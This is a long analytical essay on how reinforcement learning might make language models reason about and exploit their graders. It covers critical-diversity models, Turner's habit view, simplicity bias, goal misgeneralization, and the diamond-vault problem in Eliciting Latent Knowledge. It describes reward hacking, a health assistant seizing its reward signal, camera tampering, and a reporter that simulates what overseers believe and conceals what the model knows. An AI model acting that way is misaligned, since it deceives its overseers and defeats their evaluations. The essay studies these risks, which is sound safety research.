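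Each skill improves in proportion to the share of attempts that use it. If local skill is l = σ(y), the push on y is (1 − p)·l(1 − l). The corresponding push for skill at reasoning about the grader is p·s(1 − s). Each push is also multiplied by a "learnability", which sets how quickly that skill responds to training. Both skills can in principle reach a perfect score.

In a single environment, reasoning about the grader can become the dominant strategy in two ways. The model may already be better at it than at the skills specific to that environment, so it spreads before those skills catch up. Or the model may start out equally good at both, but improve faster with practice at reasoning about the grader.

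Reinforcing a pattern in one environment can make it more common in others. In a harmless example, Reflection AI trained a model on tasks where simulated users held back details, and the model began asking unnecessary follow-up questions in ordinary conversation. In Meinke's simplest case, N environments are all alike, and a fraction c of the reinforcement in each carries over to every other. The effective rate of learning is then 1 + (N − 1)c times the rate in one environment.

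### An example with 100 environments

Suppose the system reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts, so p = 0.01. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0.5. Within a single environment, the push on z is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 ≈ 0.003, while the push on local skill is 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25, about 83 times as large. Local skill will therefore close the gap before reasoning about the grader has time to spread.

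If the model instead trains on 100 environments, and the habit of reasoning about the grader transfers between them at 0.5 while local skills don't transfer at all, the habit's effective rate is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The push on the habit rises to about 0.15, while the push on local skill is still 0.25 in each environment.

Whether this is enough depends on what else can improve. If skill at reasoning about the grader stays at 0.8 and all learnabilities are equal, the habit grows from 1% to about 1.7% of attempts by the time local skill reaches 0.8. The habit declines once local skill is higher than that, so 100 environments are too few in this case. But if local skills improve only a third as fast, the habit passes 50% well before they reach 0.8.

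If the system also gets better at reasoning about graders, and that skill transfers at 0.5 too, 100 environments are enough for the habit to take over eventually, again with all learnabilities equal. In a single environment it still dies out. A system that learns on coding tasks what graders tend to miss would be better at guessing what the next grader will miss, which keeps the gap from closing as local skills improve.

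### Critical diversity

Meinke uses "critical diversity" to mean the smallest number of environments at which reasoning about the grader comes to dominate. This number is higher when a smaller share of attempts show such reasoning before reinforcement learning starts (a lower prior).

The simplified example shows why. Keep s at 0.8 and let local skill start at 0.5 without transferring. Dividing the equation for p by the equation for l removes time, and what remains can be integrated exactly. For the pattern to reach half of all attempts before local skill catches up, the habit's effective rate must be at least

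K = [1/p + ln((1 − p)/p) − 2] / 0.832

times that of local skill. When p is small, the term 1/p is much larger than the others. Making the pattern ten times rarer therefore multiplies the required number of environments by about ten.

| Share of attempts that start with reasoning about the grader | Environments needed, equal learnabilities | Environments needed if local skills improve a third as fast |
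|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 8 |
| 1% | 246 | 82 |
| 0.1% | 2,416 | 805 |
| 0.01% | 24,062 | 8,020 |

On a log-log plot against the prior, these points lie almost on a straight line with a slope of −1. Meinke also found a nearly straight line in a version where the grader-related skill can improve too.

The line also appeared in simulations with less uniform environments. Meinke placed each environment at a point in an abstract space, made transfer weaken with distance, and drew learnabilities and starting values at random. Three arrangements of the points gave lines with similar slopes. The heights of the lines mean little, because Meinke rescaled each arrangement to give all three a convenient critical diversity at one reference point. So we can't tell from the model whether a real training run, with its thousands of tasks, is above or below the threshold.

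The bottom of the table is also less reliable than the top. The equations assume that training reinforces a pattern with a share of 0.01% a little at every step, but a real run samples a limited number of answers. If each of 100 environments yields eight answers per step, a pattern this rare will be absent from about nine steps in ten, and it may disappear before it has been rewarded often enough to become more common.

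### What the result depends on

In the less uniform simulations, Meinke assumes that reasoning about the grader earns more reward on average than not doing so. This is plausible as long as evaluators make exploitable errors or leave their criteria unclear.

They also assume that the pattern transfers at least as well as local skills do. In the uniform version, diversity favors reasoning about the grader only if that reasoning transfers better than local skills. If everything transfers at 0.5, for example, 100 environments multiply every rate by 50.5, so training reaches the same result as in one environment, only sooner.

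A commenter on Meinke's post argued that arithmetic probably generalizes very well without involving any thought about reward. Someone replied, agreeing that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers hope for are similarly general. This is a serious problem for any prediction that variety by itself favors modeling the evaluator. Varied training also rewards checking one's work, reading instructions closely and planning, and these may transfer from coding to medicine as easily as a suspicion about the checklist does. In the toy model, all these skills are part of l. If they make up most of l, "local" is the wrong name for it, and the example's assumption of zero transfer is badly off.

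The same commenter wanted the model to count the resources each approach uses, which could strengthen or weaken the push toward reasoning about the grader. One skill at reading graders may take fewer bits to encode than a hundred local skills, as in the calculation in bits. But thinking about the grader also takes up part of each answer, and some training runs penalize long reasoning. Meinke excludes such penalties. With a penalty of k for each attempt that includes the extra reasoning, the push becomes p(1 − p)(s − l − k). A penalty of 0.05 weakens the push by a sixth when the gap s − l is 0.3, but reverses it once local skill has narrowed the gap to 0.04.

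The commenter also worried that reasoning about the grader might be useful only alongside skill at the task itself. For example, knowing that a test suite checks each feature separately helps only a system that can write the features. If so, learning to reason about the grader might add little reward compared with further improving task skill. The basic model leaves out this dependence by assuming that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't improve attempts that do think about it. Meinke acknowledges that this assumption is probably unrealistic and suggests a better version, in which task skill also raises the reward of grader-aware attempts, but not the reverse. Meinke says reasoning about the grader would prevail more easily in that version.

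Suppose, in the same example, that grader-aware attempts use the full local skill and also recover 60% of the reward that it misses, so that s = l + 0.6(1 − l). At l = 0.5 this gives 0.8, as before, but s now rises with l, and l never exceeds it. With 100 environments, reasoning about the grader makes up more than half of all attempts by the time local skill reaches about 92%, whereas previously it peaked at 1.7%. Such reasoning can therefore spread even if it depends on local skill, but not if it adds too little to that skill to offset its disadvantages.

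A model may also learn during training to use a pattern of reasoning only where it helps. *Select and Improve* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that could already use two styles of reasoning, on mixtures of two kinds of problem. The models learned to match the style to the problem, so how often they used each style closely followed the share of problems that suited it. A system might likewise reason about graders only on tasks with weak test suites. The toy model's transfer term would not capture this, because it spreads the habit to other environments whether or not they reward it.

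A system that reasons about what a good grader would want might still behave well. A commenter described a health assistant rewarded based on a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. It might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise, or suggest helpful routines. Meinke replied that even an assistant that suggested helpful routines could be a reward-seeker.

### How much the starting point matters

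Meinke's model takes the prior as a numerical input. Other work studies what happens when two patterns of thought earn the same reward and differ only in how common they are at the start.

Training can change the proportions of two patterns of behavior even when they earn equal rewards. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simple model of training that gives each pattern a weight. At each step, a pattern's log-weight changes by its current share times its advantage. Suppose a system does the intended task in 20% of attempts, aims at the grader in 10% and fails in 70%, and both kinds of success earn 1. The average reward is 0.3, so both have an advantage of 0.7. But the log-weight rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the intended task and by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for aiming at the grader. By the time failures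 have dropped to 1%, the intended task accounts for about 92% of attempts and aiming at the grader for about 7%. If the two starting shares were swapped, these final shares would be swapped too.

The AI safety group Geodesic calls these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and also considers the role of chance. In practice, training estimates its updates from a limited sample of answers. When two equally good patterns start out level, whichever appears more often in the first few samples gains a lead, which grows as training reinforces that pattern. Two runs from the same starting model can therefore end up favoring different patterns.

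A head start gives less protection when the rewards differ. Geodesic modeled a system that could either solve 80% of its tasks faithfully or use a trick that always scored. When both strategies began equally common, training led to the trick. When the trick began much rarer, the system learned the faithful solution first, but enough further training still moved it to the trick. Some runs found the trick early by luck, even from starting points that looked safe. So a good starting disposition can last permanently when the rewards are equal, but if the evaluator has exploitable errors, enough training will erode it. Geodesic's model covers only one task, so we can't tell from it whether more varied training would erode the disposition faster.

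Barzdukas and colleagues also demonstrated selection between patterns in a small but real language model. They first trained it on a mixture of two characters. "Alice" answered questions correctly when they were labeled A and refused when they were labeled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The model then answered as each character about half the time. Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A, rewarding only correct answers, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the underlying questions were the same, so training had changed which character answered rather than what the model knew. Because the researchers had built in and named both characters, the result shows that reinforcement learning can select between existing patterns but leaves open whether ordinary models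 contain patterns this distinct.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward constrains what a model does much more tightly than why it does it. Developers might therefore influence a model's reasons during training, for example with inoculation prompting, without cutting it off from high reward. Training would then be less likely to undo the change. As evidence, the essay cites a finding that models trained only on correct outcomes can still become more prone to exploit graders if the reasoning they learn from dwells on exploits. It acknowledges that neither this nor the other evidence it lists cleanly separates the effect of motives from the effect of actions.

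### Where the first reasoning about the grader could come from

In all these models, selection can act on a pattern only if it is already present, just as training could not teach the film quotation to a model that rarely produced it. Reflection AI met the same limit when it wanted its model to admit ignorance. Because the model rarely did so, the company had to train it on examples, about two thirds of them admissions of ignorance, before reinforcement learning could strengthen the behavior.

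Nobody needs to supply examples of reasoning about graders if pretraining has already done so. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants in an experiment guess its purpose and change their behavior to suit it. A language model could be like a participant who has read the experimenter's papers, because its training text includes descriptions of reward models, the qualities developers reward, and the prompts safety tests tend to use. During reinforcement learning, it may recognize a task as the kind it has read about and reason about what is likely to score well. Where the scoring is imperfect, that reasoning sometimes earns more reward than simply doing the task, and reinforcement learning makes it more common.

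On this account, training strengthens whatever reasoning came before a high score, and that reasoning occasionally includes the model's knowledge that a score exists. The model needs no prior wish for reward. Knowing about the score gives it no reason to pursue it, just as knowing some brain chemistry gives a person no reason to chase dopamine. Successive checkpoints from an OpenAI training run are consistent with this account, but also with other explanations.

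If the account is right, the prior in Meinke's model depends on what an AI model has read and how readily it connects that reading to its own situation. As the literature on AI training has grown, models have probably read more of it and connected it to themselves more readily. In the simplified example, raising the prior from 0.1% to 1% reduces the critical diversity from 2,416 environments to 246, with no change to the training tasks.

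There is experimental evidence that training on text about AI changes how a model behaves, but not yet that it leads a model to reason about graders. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion of AI behavior. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved ones raised them. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. The scores measured misaligned behavior in general, not reasoning about graders, which a model could learn as well from a neutral textbook as from a story about a dangerous machine.

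Leaving such text out of pretraining would run into the problems Cotra described for withholding this kind of knowledge. Penalizing the reasoning wherever a model writes it down could teach the model to reason the same way without writing it down. Geodesic is instead studying whether training between pretraining and reinforcement learning can give a model a starting point from which it rarely explores such patterns.

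If cues trigger the reasoning, as the demand-characteristics account holds, it should fade when a task looks nothing like a test or when a model has good reason to believe that nobody is scoring it. A schemer protecting a long-term goal would keep pursuing that goal in both cases. The account also predicts that the reasoning will become more common as models know more about their own training, even if they don't become more goal-directed.

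## The case that rewarded habits need no model of the judge

A policy might earn all its reward without reasoning about a grader, in which case training would do little to reinforce such reasoning. The researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case for this view in 2022. He argued that reward shapes a trained system but usually doesn't become its goal. He used "reward optimizer" to mean a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Turner expected reinforcement learning to produce mostly systems that pursue the activities that earned them reward in the past.

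In one of Turner's examples, a trainer presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. The network is processing trash and cans at that moment, so the update strengthens the computations that led it to put the trash away. The AI may later learn that the button causes the updates, but that knowledge alone gives it no reason to seize the button, because no thought about the button has ever preceded a reward. One objection is that the AI might think "putting this away will bring reward" early on, and training would strengthen that thought. Turner replied that an AI in a blue room could equally well think that putting the trash away leads to a blue wall, and nobody expects training to make it seek blue walls.

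A common objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. Turner answered that selection acts just as strongly on whatever always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly want other things.

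### What one rewarded episode strengthens

Suppose the assistant summarizes the record of a patient with a dangerous potassium level. It opens with that finding and earns 0.9, against a group average of 0.6. In its basic form, the update to the network's parameters θ is

Δθ = η · A · ∇log π(y|x),

where η is the step size, A is the advantage (here 0.3), and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which small changes to the parameters make this summary more likely. The evaluator affects the update only through A. The formula contains nothing about the checklist or the grader's reasons. The policy's input usually doesn't include the score either, which makes reward harder to learn as a goal than the things the policy can read about.

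The update strengthens the recognition of the dangerous level and the habit of putting urgent findings first, along with any stock phrase that happened to be in the summary. It can even strengthen a thought that played no part. Suppose the network decides whether to open with a warning using two internal features, "urgent finding" and "a checklist will score this", each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The probability of a warning is

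p = σ(w₁ · urgent + w₂ · checklist),

with both weights starting at zero. On an urgent record, a warning earns 0.9 and a plain opening earns 0.3, so the push on each weight is p(1 − p) × 0.6 = 0.15. The checklist feature gains influence although it contributed nothing to the choice.

On records with no urgent finding, the plain opening instead earns 0.9 and the warning 0.3, so the push on w₂ is −0.15, while w₁ doesn't change because its feature is absent. If the two kinds of record are equally common, w₁ grows and the pushes on w₂ at first cancel out. Later w₂ becomes negative and acts as a default against warnings, but any feature present in every episode, such as a blue wall, could have the same effect.

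A network can therefore detect the grader in every episode without making any special use of that information. The information becomes useful when it helps predict which answer will score better, for instance if checklist graders reward warnings and essay judges penalize them. Varied training creates such cases. In his original argument, Turner conceded that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-directed thinking across many of them, while strengthening each task's own skills only narrowly. But he thought the same breadth would select equally hard for systems that simply do the rewarded activities.

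In 2025 he made a larger concession, writing that he hadn't realized in 2022 that pretraining would let a language model have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement learning. He added that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts. His argument still shows that being trained by approval doesn't by itself make a system value approval. But it is much weaker against the claim that a model will predict approval and act on the prediction, and the argument from simplicity depends only on that claim.

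### When aiming at approval saves bits

A commenter replying to Redwood Research's argument about single goals and kludges raised a separate objection about compression. The aim "seek approval" shortens a policy only if it supplies something the policy would otherwise have to store. If it supplies only "I should do well on this", it replaces a very short instruction and may take more bits than it saves. The commenter, who called the comment incomplete, thought the case for such an aim would be stronger if it also helped the policy work out how to do well.

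The earlier calculation assumed that a model of the evaluator reduces the bits needed for each task from 300 to 50. This is plausible for some tasks. Suppose an assistant is asked to write an essay that a debating coach will mark. A pretrained model has learned a good deal about debating coaches, so from the rule "write what this coach will approve" it can work out that the essay should take a clear position, answer the best objection and hedge little. A policy made of shortcuts would have to store each of these habits separately.

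Suppose the assistant is writing a story for the reward model that favored "galactic". Neither policy could work out that word from knowledge of readers, so each has to find it by trial and error and store it. The policy that aims at approval also uses 50 bits to describe a judge, which doesn't help here. Code is an intermediate case. A policy that knows a test suite will run its program still has to write the program, so aiming at approval saves bits only where someone familiar with tests could guess what they miss.

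Let q be the share of tasks where the policy can infer what earns approval. Aiming at approval saves 250 bits on each of these and wastes 50 on each of the others, for an average saving of

250q − 50(1 − q) = 300q − 50 bits per task.

If q is 1, the 500-bit pointer to an existing evaluator model saves as many bits as it uses after 2 tasks, as before. This takes 5 tasks at q = 0.5 and 50 tasks at q = 0.2. If q is one sixth or less, the pointer never saves enough bits to offset its own length, however many tasks there are. Adding tasks with unpredictable judges can therefore weaken the case for modeling the evaluator.

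### Do networks prefer short descriptions?

These totals matter only if training favors rules with short descriptions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) was an early paper to argue that it does, on the grounds that a disproportionate share of a network's possible settings produce simple functions. With 16 yes-or-no features, each possible toy judge is a string of 65,536 verdicts. Almost all such strings look random, but a network with random weights is much more likely to produce a simple one than chance would suggest. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviewed several lines of work on functions of this kind that reached the same conclusion. It also noted that the bias disappears in some networks when their initial weights vary too widely, though developers don't typically use such settings.

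Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a more exact version. They treated a network as choosing the rule that minimizes

L + N · D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits and needs 0.1 extra bits per example, while a better rule takes 600 bits and needs 0.02. The shortcut has the smaller total until N reaches 500/0.08 = 6,250.

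In the experiments, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's color was easier to learn than its shape but predicted the answer less reliably. Some versions added a watermark that was more reliable than either, but to use it, a network had to memorize many arbitrary patterns, each tied to the environment the image came from. With more data, the networks switched from using color to using shape in one setup, and from shape to watermarks in the other. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

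The move to watermarks poses a problem for the claim that training ends in one general rule. In the theory, networks trained on the most data infer which environment an example comes from and then apply what they have learned about that environment. An assistant could likewise recognize a medical checklist task and apply tricks for medical checklists, without a general understanding of judges. Variety does make this harder, however, and networks needed more data to switch when they had more watermarks to memorize.

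The study also measures a rule's simplicity by its description length, which it estimates from how quickly a network learns the rule as examples accumulate. The high correlation therefore partly reflects that networks rely on what they can learn from few examples. The number of bits needed to write down "seek approval" may be a poor guide to how many examples a network would need to learn it.

### The agent that ran right

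*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. A well-known example from reinforcement learning is a video game agent that learned to run right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it on CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically and gives points only for collecting a coin. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

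A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels, which then got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline that chose at random between moving right and jumping or dropping to the right got it in 55.50%. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. This fits Turner's account, since the agent earned high reward in training, apparently without representing even the object that triggered it. But these agents learned from the screen alone and had no pretraining that could have taught them what a reward or a judge is.

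Training on 100,000 layouts didn't correct the agent because the coin was in the same place in all of them. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last 20% of each level, and its agent learned to find coins anywhere. The habit was harder to remove in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner, and it kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

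*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how such a habit can survive occasional failures. If total reward per level runs from 0 to 1 and the habit fails in 0.5% of levels, it lowers the average reward by at most 0.005. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may never remove it. The paper proves that an idealized training method would prevent this by having an adversary keep choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. Practical versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training, though they still sometimes failed.

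The proof assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that expose the habit. This assumption fails when evaluators are fallible, and the adversary would then also select tasks where the policy could earn more by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. The coin experiments avoid the problem because the coin was both what the designers wanted and what triggered the reward. They show that the right kind of variety can remove a shortcut, but they can't show whether the policy would then learn the intended task or learn to pursue approval.

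### Room for many habits

Training can also deal with a failing shortcut by adding another one. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four language models of the time did simple arithmetic. Instead of the short general procedure that exists for adding and subtracting, the models used a "bag of heuristics", in which units of the network each applied a small rule. Given 226 − 68, one unit favored every answer between 150 and 180, and other units favored answers that fit other patterns. Together they gave the most support to 158. About 200 units, roughly 1.5% of the total, in each of the middle and later layers were enough for the models to answer correctly.

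A network can also miss a compact law that fits everything it has seen. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately. When they trained it further to predict forces, its predictions implied different laws of gravity for different samples of the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the network's design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with no built-in relation between them. When they used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs and let the network see only the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces. With a longer history of positions, it fitted ellipses instead. So a network may fail to learn a compact law for reasons unrelated to the number of tasks.

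Large models also have plenty of room for shortcuts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Ten thousand shortcuts of 300 bits each would take up 3 million bits, or about 0.01% of that capacity. Everything learned in pretraining competes for the same space, but replacing the shortcuts with a model of the judge would still save very little of it.

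Speed may matter more than space. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, which works with remainders, and measured how long they took to learn the general rule. They separately measured how long the networks took to memorize an equal amount of random data. The smaller networks that could learn the task learned the rule without memorizing the answers first, even when they had enough capacity to memorize them. Memorizing took about

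12.07 · e^(11.1f)

passes through the data, where f is the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. That is about 3,100 passes at f = 0.5 but only 37 at f = 0.1. Larger networks therefore memorize the same data much faster, and above a certain size they did so before they learned the rule. With the largest datasets, however, no network size memorized first in every run.

A network's first solution can also prevent it from learning another. In Nguyen and Reddy's small transformer, the part that memorized and the part that generalized were largely independent, but they learned from the same errors. If memorizing removed nearly all the errors first, the part that generalized never developed. Likewise, if shortcuts already earned full reward, a model of the evaluator would add little.

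A network with room to spare may still face pressure to compress. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) studied networks trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's weights and so favors solutions that work with small ones. Memorizing becomes less efficient with each new example while the general rule does not, so beyond a critical amount of data the general rule is more efficient. This supports the argument that more tasks favor a shared rule. But the penalty for complexity in Wurgaft and colleagues' networks fell exponentially with width, so the pressure may be weaker in big models.

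### Replies to the habit view

One reply is that shortcuts fail on new tasks, so a policy built from them keeps losing reward if training keeps adding new tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that small transformers trained on up to about 64 regression problems could not solve new ones, while those trained on many more could. This reply holds for narrow habits, such as memorizing the answers to a test suite, but much less for habits that earn reward from many judges, such as sounding confident.

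Another reply is that training runs are too short to perfect a separate habit for every task. If 10,000 kinds of task get 20 updates each, a habit confined to one task gets 20 updates, while a pattern that transfers fully gets 200,000. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also suggests that models may never return to memorizing if there are so many tasks that memorizing barely improves the fit. These points show that training favors patterns shared across tasks, but as in Meinke's model, reasoning about the grader benefits only if it transfers better than ordinary skill.

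Reasoning models offer a better answer to the compression objection because they write out their thinking before they respond. Such a model can work out from the prompt who is likely to judge an answer and what that judge will want, so it doesn't need to store 50 bits about the judge for each task. Where the judge is unpredictable, it can use stored habits without needing extra bits. The average saving becomes 300q bits per task, which is positive whenever any judges are predictable. At q = 0.1, the savings offset the 500-bit pointer after about 17 tasks, whereas without this reasoning they never did. The reasoning does require extra computation on every answer.

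Reasoning models also weaken Turner's original argument, because reward can directly strengthen any thoughts about the evaluator that a model writes out before a high-scoring answer. But this doesn't show that such reasoning will replace habits, and a model that can work out what a judge wants can also work out what the user wants.

Current models may combine habits with more general aims. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes their misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a drive to perform well in training and evaluations.

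## The human simulator and the honest translator

Suppose training leads a model to learn one general way of answering questions instead of separate habits. The model may know things its evaluator can't see. It could report what it knows, or it could work out what the evaluator would believe and report that instead. The two policies give the same answers wherever the evaluator is right, so the evaluator's ratings may not determine which one the model learns.

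Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment. "Latent knowledge" here means information that a model uses internally but that its ordinary output doesn't show.

### The diamond in the vault

In the story, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. For each of the many sequences of actions the system considers, a network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge by the video alone. A plan that let a thief take the diamond but left a convincing picture of it in front of the camera would get an excellent rating.

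To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI is running the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in cases people can't judge.

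Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by probabilistic links. The person's net has variables such as "where the diamond is", while the predictor's might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. One possible reporter, the direct translator, works out the person's variables from the predictor's, so it finds the diamond by checking which points the diamond occupies. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the forecast video from the predictor and reproduces the reasoning of a person who has seen them.

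### One theft, two answers

Suppose a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows the room as it was, then takes the diamond. If raising the screen takes a second, the video shows it going up, but if it goes up between two frames, the video shows nothing unusual. The reporters answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
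|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| A slow thief raises the screen and takes the diamond | A screen going up | No | No |
| A fast thief raises the screen and takes the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes |

In the last case, the predictor's variables show that the diamond is in the thief's bag, and the translator reports this. The simulator ignores those variables and predicts what a person would conclude from the video. That prediction is correct, but it gives the wrong location for the diamond.

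If training contains only cases like the first two, both reporters score perfectly. If training produces the simulator, the system still has a reason to choose plans that tamper with the camera, because neither the video nor the reporter's answers will reveal the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues study such problems as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for a coherent situation in which it could produce the wrong reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method, so their counterexamples show how a method could fail but not how often it would. They chose this standard because they wanted methods that keep working however capable models become. Christiano gave roughly even odds that a method meeting it exists.

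### Labels from someone who knows more

Taking the labels from somebody better informed than the viewer would only partly solve the problem. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video truthfully. A reporter that copied an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that simulated a very thorough viewer, who checks for every software weakness a human operator might have thought of, would match all the labels and still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

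AI assistants could teach the labelers more physics, but training a network may be a more efficient way to discover a fact than any process that also explains it to people. The predictor would then still use physics that even the best-informed labeler the developers had the resources to train didn't understand, and a reporter could simulate that labeler.

*Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a model to reveal what it knows through an honest second persona, applies the same remedy to language models. It warns that if a reviewer who sees only the model's output could have written the training data, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that reviewer. The method therefore uses a data-writing model that also sees a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and knows which response came from which. This should rule out simulating an uninformed reviewer, but by the reasoning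 above, a model could still simulate an informed one.

### Which reporter is shorter

When both reporters fit the data, developers could penalize complexity. At first this seems to favor the translator, which only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, including the links between concepts and a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video.

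The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's length depends on the person it simulates, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. The translator has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms, which may become finer or stranger as the predictor grows. Defining "a person in the room" may be easy if the predictor works with solid objects, but much harder if it works with atoms or fields.

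Some invented numbers illustrate the crossover. Suppose the simulator takes 10,000 bits, and the translator covers 20 concepts, each matching a group of the predictor's variables. In a predictor with 1,024 variables, pointing to one variable takes 10 bits. If each concept covers four variables, it takes 40 bits, and all 20 concepts take 800. Now suppose the predictor grows and each concept covers proportionally more variables.

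| Variables in the predictor | Variables per concept | Translator for 20 concepts (bits) | Translator for 1 concept (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 800 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 3,840 | 192 | 10,000 |
| 16,384 | 64 | 17,920 | 896 | 10,000 |
| 65,536 | 256 | 81,920 | 4,096 | 10,000 |
| 262,144 | 1,024 | 368,640 | 18,432 | 10,000 |

With 20 concepts, the simulator becomes the shorter reporter somewhere between 4,096 and 16,384 variables. The simulator needs its model of the person even for one question, so training a separate reporter for a single question delays the crossover, though it doesn't prevent it.

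The numbers hold only if a concept has no shorter description than a list of its variables. If the 1,024 variables in the last row were "everything inside this box", the translator would stay short. Christiano and colleagues constructed a case without such a shortcut, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three fixed rules. Their predictor tracks every cell, while their imaginary people see only how many cells are alive in large blocks and have rough rules about objects that drift, flicker or collide. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the objects' size. The people's rules grow more slowly, so the simulator is shorter for large enough objects.

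It is unclear how far real models are from this case. Christiano and colleagues conceded that their physics example was unrealistic, and that language models might think mostly in human concepts. If so, translation could stay easy even for a very large model.

The simulator could also be shorter than the table suggests. A predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them probably models people already, and the reporter could reuse that model. If reusing it took only the 500-bit pointer from the earlier calculation, the simulator would be shorter than the 20-concept translator in every row. Christiano and colleagues considered this kind of reuse but focused on a simulator built from scratch, because that simulator would remain a problem even if reuse were prevented.

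### Which reporter is faster

Developers could penalize computation instead. To answer any question, the simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion, which can take a long time. The predictor has already done its own reasoning to forecast the video, so the translator can look up the results.

Suppose the translator takes 5,000 steps per question, however hard the question is. The simulator takes 1,000 steps on an easy question and 100,000 on a hard one. If a share h of the training questions are hard, the simulator's average is

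1,000 + 99,000h steps.

This exceeds 5,000 when h is above about 4%. But if all the training questions are easy, the simulator is five times as fast as the translator. A larger predictor can also remove the translator's advantage. If looking up an answer takes 200,000 steps, the simulator is faster for any mix of these questions, and the developers would have to find harder questions.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this approach than about a complexity penalty, and could not rule out that some dataset would make it work. But the dataset would need questions that the simulator answers slowly and the translator answers quickly, and people would have to be sure of the answers. An encrypted message, for example, would slow the simulator down, but the predictor probably couldn't read it either.

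A refinement penalizes the reporter for waiting. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can answer "no" as soon as the thief has the diamond. The simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, in case the thief's screen later rips and reveals the theft. This refinement fails if the thief disables the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal anything. Nobody can say then whether the diamond will be safe, but people are already certain to think it is. A reporter that answers as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is would therefore answer sooner than the translator, and sometimes wrongly.

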